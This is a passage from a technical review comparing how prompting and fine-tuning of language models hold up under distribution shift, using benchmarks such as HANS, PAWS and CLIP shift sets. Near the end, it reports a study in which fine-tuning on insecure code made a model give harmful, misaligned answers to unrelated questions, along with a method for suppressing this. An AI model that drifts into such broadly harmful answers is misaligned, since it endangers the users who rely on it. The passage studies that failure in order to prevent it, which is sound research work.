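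Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the prior. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with flipped labels, whereas Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning, never fell below chance. But text-davinci-002 was also trained on instructions, and it followed the flipped labels more often than PaLM did. The effect must therefore depend on the kind of tuning or on the model being tuned.

A model's prior may be enough to recognise a favourable review, but if the labels are arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", the model can learn which one to use only from the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues used numbers as labels and reassigned them at random for each prompt, because "0" tends to go with negative sentiment in pretraining text. Small models did poorly and gained little from more demonstrations. OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 matched their ordinary scores with only 16 demonstrations.

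On RTE, Wei and colleagues found that two smaller versions of Codex, OpenAI's models for code, performed at chance when the labels were "foo" and "bar", while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%. Their results for the largest GPT-3 model conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. When Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels, that model lost more accuracy than smaller GPT-3 models on many tasks. The two studies used different datasets and prompts, so neither establishes a size at which task learning begins, but both suggest that task learning becomes more important in larger models.

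Pan and colleagues also found that performance with arbitrary labels improved more slowly on NLI than on sentiment analysis. They infer that models rely more on natural prompts and pretraining priors for NLI because it is harder. The third position may therefore be closer to the truth for NLI than for easier tasks, which matters because much of the evidence on robustness comes from two NLI datasets, MNLI and HANS.

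### Demonstrations from another source

According to the third position, demonstrations from a different dataset should do almost as well as those from the target dataset. Wei and colleagues tested this using arbitrary labels on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The figures are percentage accuracies on SST-2.

| Model | SST-2 demonstrations | Rotten Tomatoes demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
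| text-ada-001 | 80 | 44 |
| text-babbage-001 | 91 | 61 |
| text-curie-001 | 94 | 90 |
| text-davinci-001 | 93 | 92 |

The two larger models lost almost no performance, but the arbitrary labels make this result hard to explain under the third position. The models had to learn the meaning of "foo" and "bar" from the demonstrations, and what they learned carried over to the other dataset. A small gap therefore doesn't always mean that a model learned little from its examples. A defender of that position could reply that the demonstrations only supplied names for two categories the models already knew. The shift is also mild, since both datasets consist of film reviews.

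Min and colleagues also replaced the demonstration inputs with random sentences from an outside corpus, keeping the usual labels. For most of the models and scoring methods they tested, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points, more than it typically fell with random labels. In one case, the model did worse with these demonstrations than with none. They suggest that text from the right distribution makes the task more like the word prediction used in pretraining.

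This result contradicts the claim that the distribution of the demonstrations matters little, at least if taken literally. But a random sentence labeled with a sentiment also illustrates sentiment analysis poorly. A more defensible claim is that the source of the demonstrations matters little as long as they make the task clear. This claim is consistent with the drop with random sentences and with GPT-3's similar scores with source and target demonstrations, but not with the large losses of the two smallest models in the table.

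### Tasks outside pretraining

Most research datasets are a poor test of whether models can learn something new, since the task, or even the test items, may have appeared in the pretraining data. Kossen and colleagues built a task from private messages between two members of their team, which could not have been in any pretraining corpus. The task was to identify which of the two had written a given message. Llama 2 models did significantly better than chance, and accuracy rose with more demonstrations and larger models. Since the models could not have learned the two writing styles in pretraining, they must have learned them from the demonstrations.

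Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, object that a model may have encountered other authorship problems in pretraining, in which case it would be applying a familiar kind of rule to new people. To control the training data completely, they trained separate copies of GPT-2 from scratch on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of a function, and the model had to predict the output for the next input.

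The models handled new functions of the kind they had trained on almost without error. On a different kind of function, a model's error approached that of the best function from its training class, fitted to the same examples. For example, the model trained on linear functions treated quadratic data much as linear regression would. More demonstrations brought its predictions closer to the best linear fit but not to the correct quadratic values.

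Wang and colleagues also question whether success with arbitrary labels demonstrates task learning. A model could use a rule from pretraining to find the demonstrations that resemble the test item, then copy their label. In their experiments, a model trained on enough different labels could use entirely new ones, but only while the underlying rule was linear, as in training. When they made the rule quadratic, the model failed even if the correct label appeared in the prompt. Pan and colleagues themselves had said that what they called task learning might be an advanced form of recognition.

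The evidence from full-scale language models is less clear. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a task in which a random mathematical rule sorted words into ten classes, and the model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. A GPT-2 trained on the task could do it, so the task was possible. But the rule was unrelated to what the words mean to people, so Llama's failure doesn't show that a model would fail on an unfamiliar rule that a person could explain.

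Wei and colleagues got a more favourable result with a numerical task. They gave the model a list of points with 16 coordinates each and asked whether a new point lay above or below an unstated threshold. Code-davinci-002 beat chance by 19 percentage points, although a standard statistical classifier did better. Perhaps the model had already learned linear rules from numerical data in pretraining. Such an explanation is hard to rule out for any success, because nobody can list all the kinds of rules in a large pretraining corpus.

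### Choosing among familiar rules

If models apply rules from pretraining, they need some way to choose between them. Wang and colleagues propose that they favour the rule that makes the fewest errors on the demonstrations, which they call a low-test-error preference. ("Test" here refers to the examples in the prompt.)

As an invented example, suppose pretraining included only two rules, A (y = x) and B (y = 3x). The prompt demonstrates a new rule, y = x², with three examples: 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9. Rule A predicts 1, 2 and 3, so its squared errors are 0, 4 and 36, which total 40. Rule B predicts 3, 6 and 9, so its squared errors are 4, 4 and 0, which total only 8, and the model should therefore favour B.

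In a simplified version of the theory, with fixed rules that came with the same inputs in pretraining, the weights of the two rules change as follows:

> (weight of B / weight of A) after the prompt = (weight of B / weight of A) before the prompt × exp[(E_A − E_B) / (2σ²)]

E_A and E_B are the total squared errors, and σ² is the amount of noise the model assumes in the outputs. If the rules started with equal weight and σ² is 4, the ratio is e⁴, or about 55 to 1. For the input 4, rule A gives 4 and rule B gives 12, so the weighted average is about 11.9. The correct answer is 16, which the model misses despite using its demonstrations well, because the right rule was not among those available to it.

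Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for noisy linear rules, in which each rule can also adjust to the demonstrations. Which rule a model applies also depends on how closely the inputs in the prompt resemble those that accompanied each rule in pretraining, so the source of the demonstrations can affect the outcome. They also tested the preference in a language model, using sentences that could be sorted by sentiment, type or location and labelling them with meaningless strings. With more demonstrations, the model increasingly sorted by the criterion that had determined the labels.

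The formula also suggests why pretraining might determine robustness to shortcuts. If two rules fit the demonstrations equally well, E_A equals E_B, and the ratio of their weights remains the same as it was after pretraining. A few random MNLI pairs will seldom distinguish real implication from the lexical overlap heuristic. The model's behaviour on HANS would then depend on which rule had more weight after pretraining. This is a hypothesis, because it extends a theory of simple numerical functions to language.

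### Syntax as a test of the prior

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, studied exactly this kind of ambiguity. In one task, models turned statements into questions after eight demonstrations such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", which becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" A model could get every demonstration right by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or by moving whichever auxiliary comes first. The OOD test used sentences on which the two rules disagree:

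> My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks.

The correct question begins with "Haven't", but the shortcut produces "Have". In a second task, models changed verbs from the past to the present tense. They could make each verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun, and again the two rules gave different answers only on the test sentences.

Most models did well on sentences like the demonstrations, but their results varied widely on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on questions and roughly matched it on tense. Code-davinci-002, whose pretraining included a large amount of code, was the best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the nested structure of code helps models learn the nested structure of sentences. Text-davinci-003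 generalised worse than similar models that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

These comparisons support the third position, because the models received similar prompts but differed in their earlier training. But they don't isolate the effect of code. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens, and the version in the experiment was also instruction-tuned. For the OpenAI models, the sizes and training data given are outsiders' estimates.

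The same study tested models on 600 HANS items with eight demonstrations from MNLI. For the last column, the demonstrations also included a written analysis of the sentences, and the model had to write a similar one before answering. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Non-entailment, with written analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 46 |
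| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 79 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 | 59 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 91 | 57 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 70 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 58 |

Code pretraining brought no clear advantage here, since CodeLlama and Llama 2 scored almost the same on non-entailment without the written analysis. PaLM and Flan-PaLM have the same size and almost the same pretraining, but PaLM scored 60% on non-entailment and the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM scored 39%. Text-davinci-002 scored higher on non-entailment than code-davinci-002, the model it is based on, but it also scored 20 points lower on entailment, so it may just have answered "no" more often. "Pretraining" in the third position therefore has to include all the training a model received before it saw the prompt.

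Even so, earlier training alone doesn't determine the result. Asking for a written analysis lowered code-davinci-002's non-entailment accuracy from 81% to 59% without any change to its weights. Si and colleagues had tested this model on HANS with 16 demonstrations from MNLI, and their three non-entailment scores average 64%, 17 points below Mueller and colleagues' 81%. With 300 non-entailment items, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The number, choice or wording of the demonstrations probably mattered, which is hard to explain under the third position if demonstrations do little more than identify the task.

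### When the prior is harmful

The third position implies only that prompted models' strengths and weaknesses come from earlier training, not that the models are robust. For example, a premise might say that tourists photographed the Eiffel Tower, and the hypothesis might say that Paris is the capital of France. The hypothesis is true but does not follow from the premise. A model that answers from stored facts will say "Yes", and demonstrations that only identify the task as NLI won't prevent this error. Si and colleagues likewise suspected that GPT-3's remaining errors on HANS came from pretraining.

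A skill learned in pretraining may also depend on familiar text, which would explain why ICL did poorly with rare tokens in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. If prompting were robust only because it leaves the weights unchanged, its robustness should not have depended so heavily on the choice of symbols.

### Separating the prior from learning

The best evidence that models do learn from a prompt comes from cases where pretraining could not have supplied the answer, such as the private messages and the flipped labels. New information is another such case, and Lampinen and colleagues' models generally used it more flexibly from a prompt than after fine-tuning. A defender of the third position can reply that pretraining supplied the ability to reason about a text, if not the facts.

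That reply makes the position hard to refute. Everything a prompted model can do depends on weights fixed before it saw the prompt, so one can always credit the result to earlier training. A testable version has to make the narrower claim that the model would have done about as well on the shifted data without learning from the labelled examples.

An experiment could test this by measuring in-distribution and OOD accuracy, first with correct labels and then with the same labels shuffled among the demonstrations. The invented scores below are percentages for a task with two equally common labels.

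| Case | Correct labels: in-distribution | Correct labels: OOD | Shuffled labels: in-distribution | Shuffled labels: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill comes from the prior | 82 | 79 | 80 | 78 |
| The model learns a rule that transfers | 82 | 79 | 51 | 50 |
| The model learns a rule that does not transfer | 82 | 55 | 51 | 50 |

With correct labels, the gap is 3 points in both of the first two cases, so the usual comparison of prompting with fine-tuning would treat them as equally robust. Only the results with shuffled labels show that the model in the first case barely used its examples. The experiment should include a run with no demonstrations, since wrong labels may confuse a model that could otherwise recognise the task. It should also use enough demonstrations for learning to be visible, because 16 were too few to show much of it in Min and colleagues' models.

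Fine-tuning the same model on the same correct and shuffled labels would then show whether the two methods differ in what they learn or only in how much of the prior they keep. To test the role of pretraining directly, researchers would have to pretrain two models of the same size on corpora that are identical except that only one includes text separating the real rule from the shortcut. If the third position is right, the models should do equally well on examples like the demonstrations but differ on the challenge set.

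## Whether fine-tuning removes robustness the model already had

A fine-tuned model starts from the same pretrained weights as a prompted one. If prompting's robustness comes from pretraining, a fine-tuned model that does worse on shifted data must have lost some of what it learned in pretraining or stopped using it. Changing the weights might damage what the model learned, whatever the training examples are. Or the training data might leave out cases where a shortcut fails, so nothing discourages the model from relying on it. If the first explanation is right, developers should limit how far the weights move, and if the second is right, they should change the data.

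### One model before and after training

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested RoBERTa-large before any task training and again as they added training examples. The model could answer even before this training because they used pattern-based fine-tuning.

They trained on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples at each size. The table gives median scores after training on 512 examples per label, using F1 for QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the rest. The Scramble Test, a challenge set for models trained on SNLI, includes sentence pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman".

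| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Pattern-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Pattern-based, with 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Pattern-based, with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
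| Fine-tuning with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Ordinary pattern-based fine-tuning raised all three in-distribution scores by more than 30 points and lowered all three challenge scores. The change was clearest on the lexical overlap part of HANS, where accuracy rose to 100% on entailment pairs and fell below 10% on non-entailment pairs as the number of examples grew. By then the model labeled almost every pair as entailment, as the lexical overlap heuristic predicts. The smaller RoBERTa and both sizes of BERT also lost accuracy on HANS, ending at about 50%. Three other patterns gave similar results with the larger RoBERTa.

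But the untrained model had little robustness to lose. Its 62.6% on HANS is modestly above chance. Its F1 of 35.4 on QQP is worse than labeling every pair a paraphrase, which would score about 54 because roughly 37% of the pairs are paraphrases. The fall on PAWS is therefore poor evidence that training destroyed a skill. The HANS result is stronger evidence, because the untrained model was above chance on both MNLI and HANS.

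### Keeping the weights near their starting values

Utama and colleagues treated the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. Their remedy adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

> L = α · L_FT + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_FT is the usual training loss, θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ* is its pretrained value. λ, set to 5,000, determines the strength of the penalty. α rises along an S-shaped curve during training and reaches one half after 60% of the steps, so the penalty has most influence early on and little at the end. An older method, elastic weight consolidation, protects each weight according to its importance for the original task. Measuring that importance requires data from the original task, so Utama and colleagues used a simpler version that treats all weights alike.

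The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. It recovered about a third of the losses on PAWS and the Scramble Test, while lowering scores on QQP and SNLI by less than a point. On HANS it helped most at intermediate amounts of data, around 32 examples per label. Freezing the first 18 layers was less reliable. It preserved slightly more accuracy on HANS than the penalty did, but it lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points and made the Scramble Test result worse than ordinary fine-tuning did.

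These gains are consistent with weight changes reducing robustness. They would also occur if the fine-tuning data were the cause, because a model that must stay close to its starting point is less likely to learn a shortcut from its examples.

Another of their experiments suggests that the harm comes from the data rather than the number of updates. They trained a model on 32 examples per label for as many steps as one pass through 512 per label would take, and it still did better on HANS than the model trained on 512. If each update did similar harm, both models should have lost about the same amount of robustness. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model that already fits its few examples gets smaller updates. Extra examples also don't harm every model. Mosbach and colleagues found that larger OPT models improved on HANS as examples were added.

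### Feature distortion

The most detailed explanations of how weight updates could make a model lose robustness come from studies of image classifiers. The usual references are three studies from 2021 and 2022, none of which tested a language model.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains a new output layer and freezes the rest of the model. Across ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution, compared with 83% for linear probing. Out-of-distribution, fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%.

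Their explanation uses a simplified model with two layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and a vector v, the output layer, turns the features into a prediction, f(x) = vᵀBx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the right answers, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

> ∇_B L = 2v (XBᵀv − Y)ᵀ X

Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs. Training therefore changes the features only in directions that the training inputs span, and leaves them unchanged in any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. But the output layer adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

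An invented example shows how fine-tuning can remove robustness. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining supplies a perfect feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The prediction is v times this feature, so v should be 1, but a new output layer starts at v = 2. In the training data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing lowers v to 1, which gives correct answers everywhere. Fine-tuning with very small steps changes v and b₁ together and stops at v ≈ 1.82 and b₁ ≈ 0.55. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But b₂ is still 1, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 the model predicts 1.82 instead of 1.

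The remedy is to train the output layer alone first and then fine-tune the whole model. In the example, fine-tuning would start from v = 1 with no error, so nothing would change. In the experiments, this two-step method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point in-distribution and 10 points OOD, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. When the features were good and the shift was large, stopping ordinary fine-tuning early did not help, because its OOD accuracy never matched linear probing's. With poorer features or a very small shift, fine-tuning could do better than linear probing on OOD data too.

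The theory applies best to fine-tuning with a new, randomly initialised output layer. Pattern-based fine-tuning keeps the existing layer, so it should avoid much of this distortion. But in Utama and colleagues' experiment, it scored only 2.2 points higher on HANS than fine-tuning with a new layer, and 7.8 points lower than the model before fine-tuning. A random output layer can therefore explain only a small part of the loss, although the existing layer could also cause some distortion because it starts out wrong on half of MNLI.

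### Averaging weights

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without training on the task by choosing the best-matching caption from options such as "a photo of a lemon". Like a prompted language model, it has a zero-shot ability that fine-tuning could damage.

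*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning all the weights of a small CLIP model raised its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 75.9% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 48.7% to 44.2%. Changes on individual sets ranged from a gain of 8.8 points to a loss of 12.3.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in the usual way and then took a weighted average of each weight before and after training:

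> θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Weight averaging combines each weight of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with the matching weight of the fine-tuned model, θ₁, in proportions set by a number α between 0 and 1. At the recommended default of α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. On the five shifted datasets derived from ImageNet, averaging improved accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods and by 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot model. On six other shifts, the averaged model was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and it lost at most 0.3 points on the reference data.

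Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network no better than a randomly initialised one, because a network's outputs do not depend linearly on its weights. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights works because both models share the same starting point, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between them. When training changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the two models' outputs. The method therefore seems to combine two models that make different errors. Its success doesn't show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the lost ability, since the zero-shot weights supply that ability to the averaged model.

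Wortsman and colleagues also list results for training only a new classifier on the frozen features of a larger CLIP model. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. Distorted features can't explain this small loss, because the features did not change. The classifier must have learned to use them in a way that suited ImageNet better than the other sets.

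### When robustness disappears but accuracy rises

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image models pretrained on large collections, including JFT, a Google set of 300 million images, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's, though some remained on two other shifted sets. Models trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

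During fine-tuning, the pretrained models' OOD accuracy kept rising even as their effective robustness fell. CLIP, by contrast, lost accuracy on several shifted datasets. A fine-tuned model is a worse choice for shifted data only if fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on that data, as it did with CLIP.

Andreassen and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning reduces effective robustness because the model forgets its pretraining task. Fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but left effective robustness no higher, so remembering the pretraining task was not enough to preserve it. Fine-tuning on the hardest CIFAR-10 images produced more effective robustness than fine-tuning on the easiest, though both gave lower accuracy than a random selection.

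Fine-tuning affected two kinds of robustness differently in a study of image models. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models during fine-tuning with seven methods. Resistance to adversarial attacks, which make tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors, rose early and then declined. On one dataset it peaked at about 25% after 400 steps and ended near 10%, while in-distribution accuracy climbed to about 90%. Accuracy on unfamiliar styles of image, such as sketches, showed no such trade-off and closely tracked in-distribution accuracy.

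### The few examples that contradict the shortcut

For language models, the best evidence that the data are responsible comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. Among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs, they found 727 counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because they matched words differently.

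Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models do well on HANS by generalising from these 727 pairs. They ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest-ranked. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily as more pairs were removed. With 6.4% of the training data gone, most pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so the near-chance result also reflects the loss of many pairs with only partial overlap.

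In a second, more precise removal experiment, Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with several NLI datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Accuracy fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 QQP pairs that had the same words but different meanings, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random QQP pairs. In-distribution accuracy stayed at 91.3% in every case, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

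Counterexamples also take longer to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, its in-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the counterexamples needed more than 15 passes to approach zero. With 20 passes, selecting the checkpoint by in-distribution accuracy, they obtained these results on HANS:

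| Model | Pretraining text | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, without pretraining | None | 49.9 |
| BERT, smaller | 16 GB | 62.5 |
| BERT, larger | 16 GB | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 160 GB | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 160 GB | 77.1 |

The improvements were largest in the lexical overlap category, which contains about 85% of the 727 counterexamples. The smaller RoBERTa reached 88.5% there, compared with 70.0% on the constituent category and 63.9% on subsequence. PAWS was harder than HANS for every model, even after training directly on PAWS examples, so a small number of counterexamples may be enough for some shortcuts but not others.

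The larger RoBERTa also appears in Utama and colleagues' study, which allows a rough comparison. It scored 62.6% on HANS before fine-tuning, 54.8% after 1,536 MNLI examples and 77.1% after the full set. The last figure comes from a different recipe with a new output layer, which should have lowered the score. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights and left the model more accurate on HANS than before.

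The smaller training set may have done more harm because it contained few or no counterexamples to the shortcut. If Tu and colleagues' 727 counterexamples are spread evenly over MNLI's non-entailment pairs, a sample with 512 pairs per label contains about three of them, and a sample with 16 per label will usually contain none. The shortcut then adds almost nothing to the training loss, and more passes over the same examples can't correct it. This would explain why longer training on a small sample did not restore accuracy in one study, while longer training on the full dataset helped in the other.

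The data can't be the whole explanation, though. Most small samples also contain few pairs that strongly support the heuristic, and the model already had some ability to resist it before fine-tuning. Training on the same examples with a penalty on weight changes preserved part of that ability. Most plausibly, fine-tuning can override a useful prior when the data give no reason to keep it, and enough counterexamples can restore or replace what was lost.

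### Newer work on language models

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 tried to prevent fine-tuning from teaching spurious associations, one by rewriting the examples and the other by restricting the updates.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, rewrote reasoning problems so that a model could not rely on familiar associations between events. GPT-4o-mini identified the events in each problem, such as husbands setting an alarm, and replaced them with symbols. A program then assigned random capital letters to the symbols so that no letter was regularly paired with any answer. The resulting training problems kept the logical structure but not the original subject matter.

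Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about logical deduction. One shifted test swaps events to make unlikely statements, and the other replaces the events with random strings. The figures are percentage accuracies for models that gave only the final answer.

| Training data | Original test | Swapped events | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary examples | 99.75 | 61.5 | 71.25 |
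| 100 rewritten examples | 89.0 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| 90% of the dataset, ordinary | 100 | 58.0 | 77.25 |
| 90% of the dataset, rewritten | 99.25 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

Both methods changed the weights, so changing the weights does not by itself produce a large robustness gap. Adding more ordinary examples did not improve results on the test with swapped events, as one would expect if those examples all share the same regularity. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, rewriting made much less difference with the full dataset. For models that gave only the answer, accuracy on swapped events rose from 86.5% to 89.4%.

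The method also rewrites each test question, so part of the gain comes from making the shifted tests resemble the training data. Gui and Ji give no score for Qwen before fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether ordinary training removed any robustness. Qwen may have had little to begin with. GPT-4o-mini, which they did not fine-tune, scored 83.5% on the original PrOntoQA test and 61.25% with swapped events.

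Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, restricted the weight updates and left the data unchanged. They studied cases in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, for example when a model trained to write insecure code also gives harmful answers to general questions. Their method, GRASP, relies on the assumption that the unwanted trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task, which varies between examples, pushes them in many directions.

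GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest single direction in the change to each weight matrix, described by two unit vectors u and v. It then discards that training and starts again, removing this direction from each gradient g:

> g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The angle brackets measure how far g points along uvᵀ. The pretrained weights keep their existing component in that direction, but training can't add to it. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0% of a 32-billion-parameter coding model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. With GRASP, none were, and performance on the coding task was 92.3%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary fine-tuning.

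An experiment on financial advice from Reddit includes the model before fine-tuning as a baseline. Fine-tuning on right-leaning posts raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, or to 0.397 with GRASP. The substance of the model's financial advice, which GPT-4o rated from 0 to 5, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP. Fine-tuning therefore reduced quality somewhat even on the subject the model was trained on, and most of that loss remained after GRASP had removed the strongest direction.

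Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite an earlier result by Betley and colleagues that also points to the data. Training on insecure code made models broadly misaligned, but training on the same code presented as educational did not, even though the weights changed in both cases. GRASP may be less suited to the shortcuts in HANS, because word overlap is a strong clue in only a small share of MNLI pairs, whereas a persona or political slant can run through a whole dataset. The study did not test GRASP on NLI challenge sets.

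### An experiment to separate the causes

To test whether weight changes or the training data cause the loss of robustness, researchers could take a recent model that scores well above chance on both labels of HANS and fine-tune copies of it on different versions of MNLI. One version would contain no counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, one would have the usual few, and one would have as many counterexamples as supporting pairs. The versions should match in size, topics and label proportions, and training should continue until the weights have moved about equally far in each copy. Weight changes would be the cause if accuracy on HANS's non-entailment items fell by the same amount in every copy, and the data would be the cause if it fell only in copies trained with few or no counterexamples.

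Researchers could also fine-tune another copy of the model on an unrelated task, such as sorting news by topic, and then test it on HANS with the original prompt. If that copy lost robustness, MNLI's shortcuts could not be the cause. To find out whether a loss is permanent, researchers could give each damaged copy a few counterexamples and compare how fast it recovers with how fast a model that never had the ability learns it. Much faster recovery would suggest that fine-tuning had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

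## Whether models pick up shortcuts from the examples in a prompt

A prompt can contain a misleading pattern just as a training set can. The pattern doesn't change the model's weights, but the model can still follow it while the prompt is present. To test for this, researchers plant a cue that matches the label in every demonstration, then break the match in the test items. In a sentiment prompt, for example, the cue might be the sentence "This is a shortcut."

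> Review: A warm and funny film. This is a shortcut. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: Two hours of boredom. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: The best acting of the year. This is a shortcut. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: A dull and clumsy script. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: I wanted my money back. This is a shortcut. Sentiment:

Two rules fit all four demonstrations. A model could judge the reviewer's opinion, or it could answer "positive" whenever the extra sentence appears. The rules give different answers for the last review, so the model's answer there indicates which rule it followed.

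### Planted cues

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used this design on GPT-2 and OPT models with four demonstrations. Their cues included letters, symbols, common and rare words, whole sentences and writing styles. The table averages their main results over three sets of film and product reviews. The last two columns give the loss in percentage points when the cue appears in test reviews with the opposite label.

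| Model | Accuracy without the cue (%) | Loss with a common word | Loss with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 51.1 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 62.3 | 33.7 | 50.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 87.8 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 85.3 | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 90.0 | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 93.3 | 20.2 | 33.2 |

Accuracy sometimes fell far below chance. On product reviews, the sentence cue lowered OPT-2.7B's accuracy from 89.3% to 30.7%. To check whether the extra text had simply confused the models, Tang and colleagues also tried the cue in the demonstrations alone and in the test reviews alone. Accuracy then changed by less than 5 points in almost every case. The large losses therefore came from the link between cue and label. The models could only have learned that link from the prompt, since nothing in ordinary text connects "This is a shortcut" with a good review.

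Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues, but their results only partly support this. The smallest GPT-2 had barely learned the task, so it had little accuracy to lose. Among the OPT models, the loss from the sentence cue hardly changes with size, and the loss from the word cue is clearly larger only at 13 billion parameters. In a second task, models had to find the director's name in a question about a film. A cue word marked the director in the demonstrations but an actor in the test items. OPT-1.3B lost 15.6 points on this task, while OPT-13B lost only 6.6.

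The position of the cue mattered more consistently. The cue did the most harm at the end of the text and the least at a random position. Repeating the cue increased the harm, while going from two demonstrations to eight generally reduced it. Choosing demonstrations that scored well on ordinary data did not help. A biblical or Shakespearean style also worked as a cue. This is more realistic than a planted sentence, because one class of texts in a real collection could easily come from a different kind of writer.

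### Shortcuts that arise by accident

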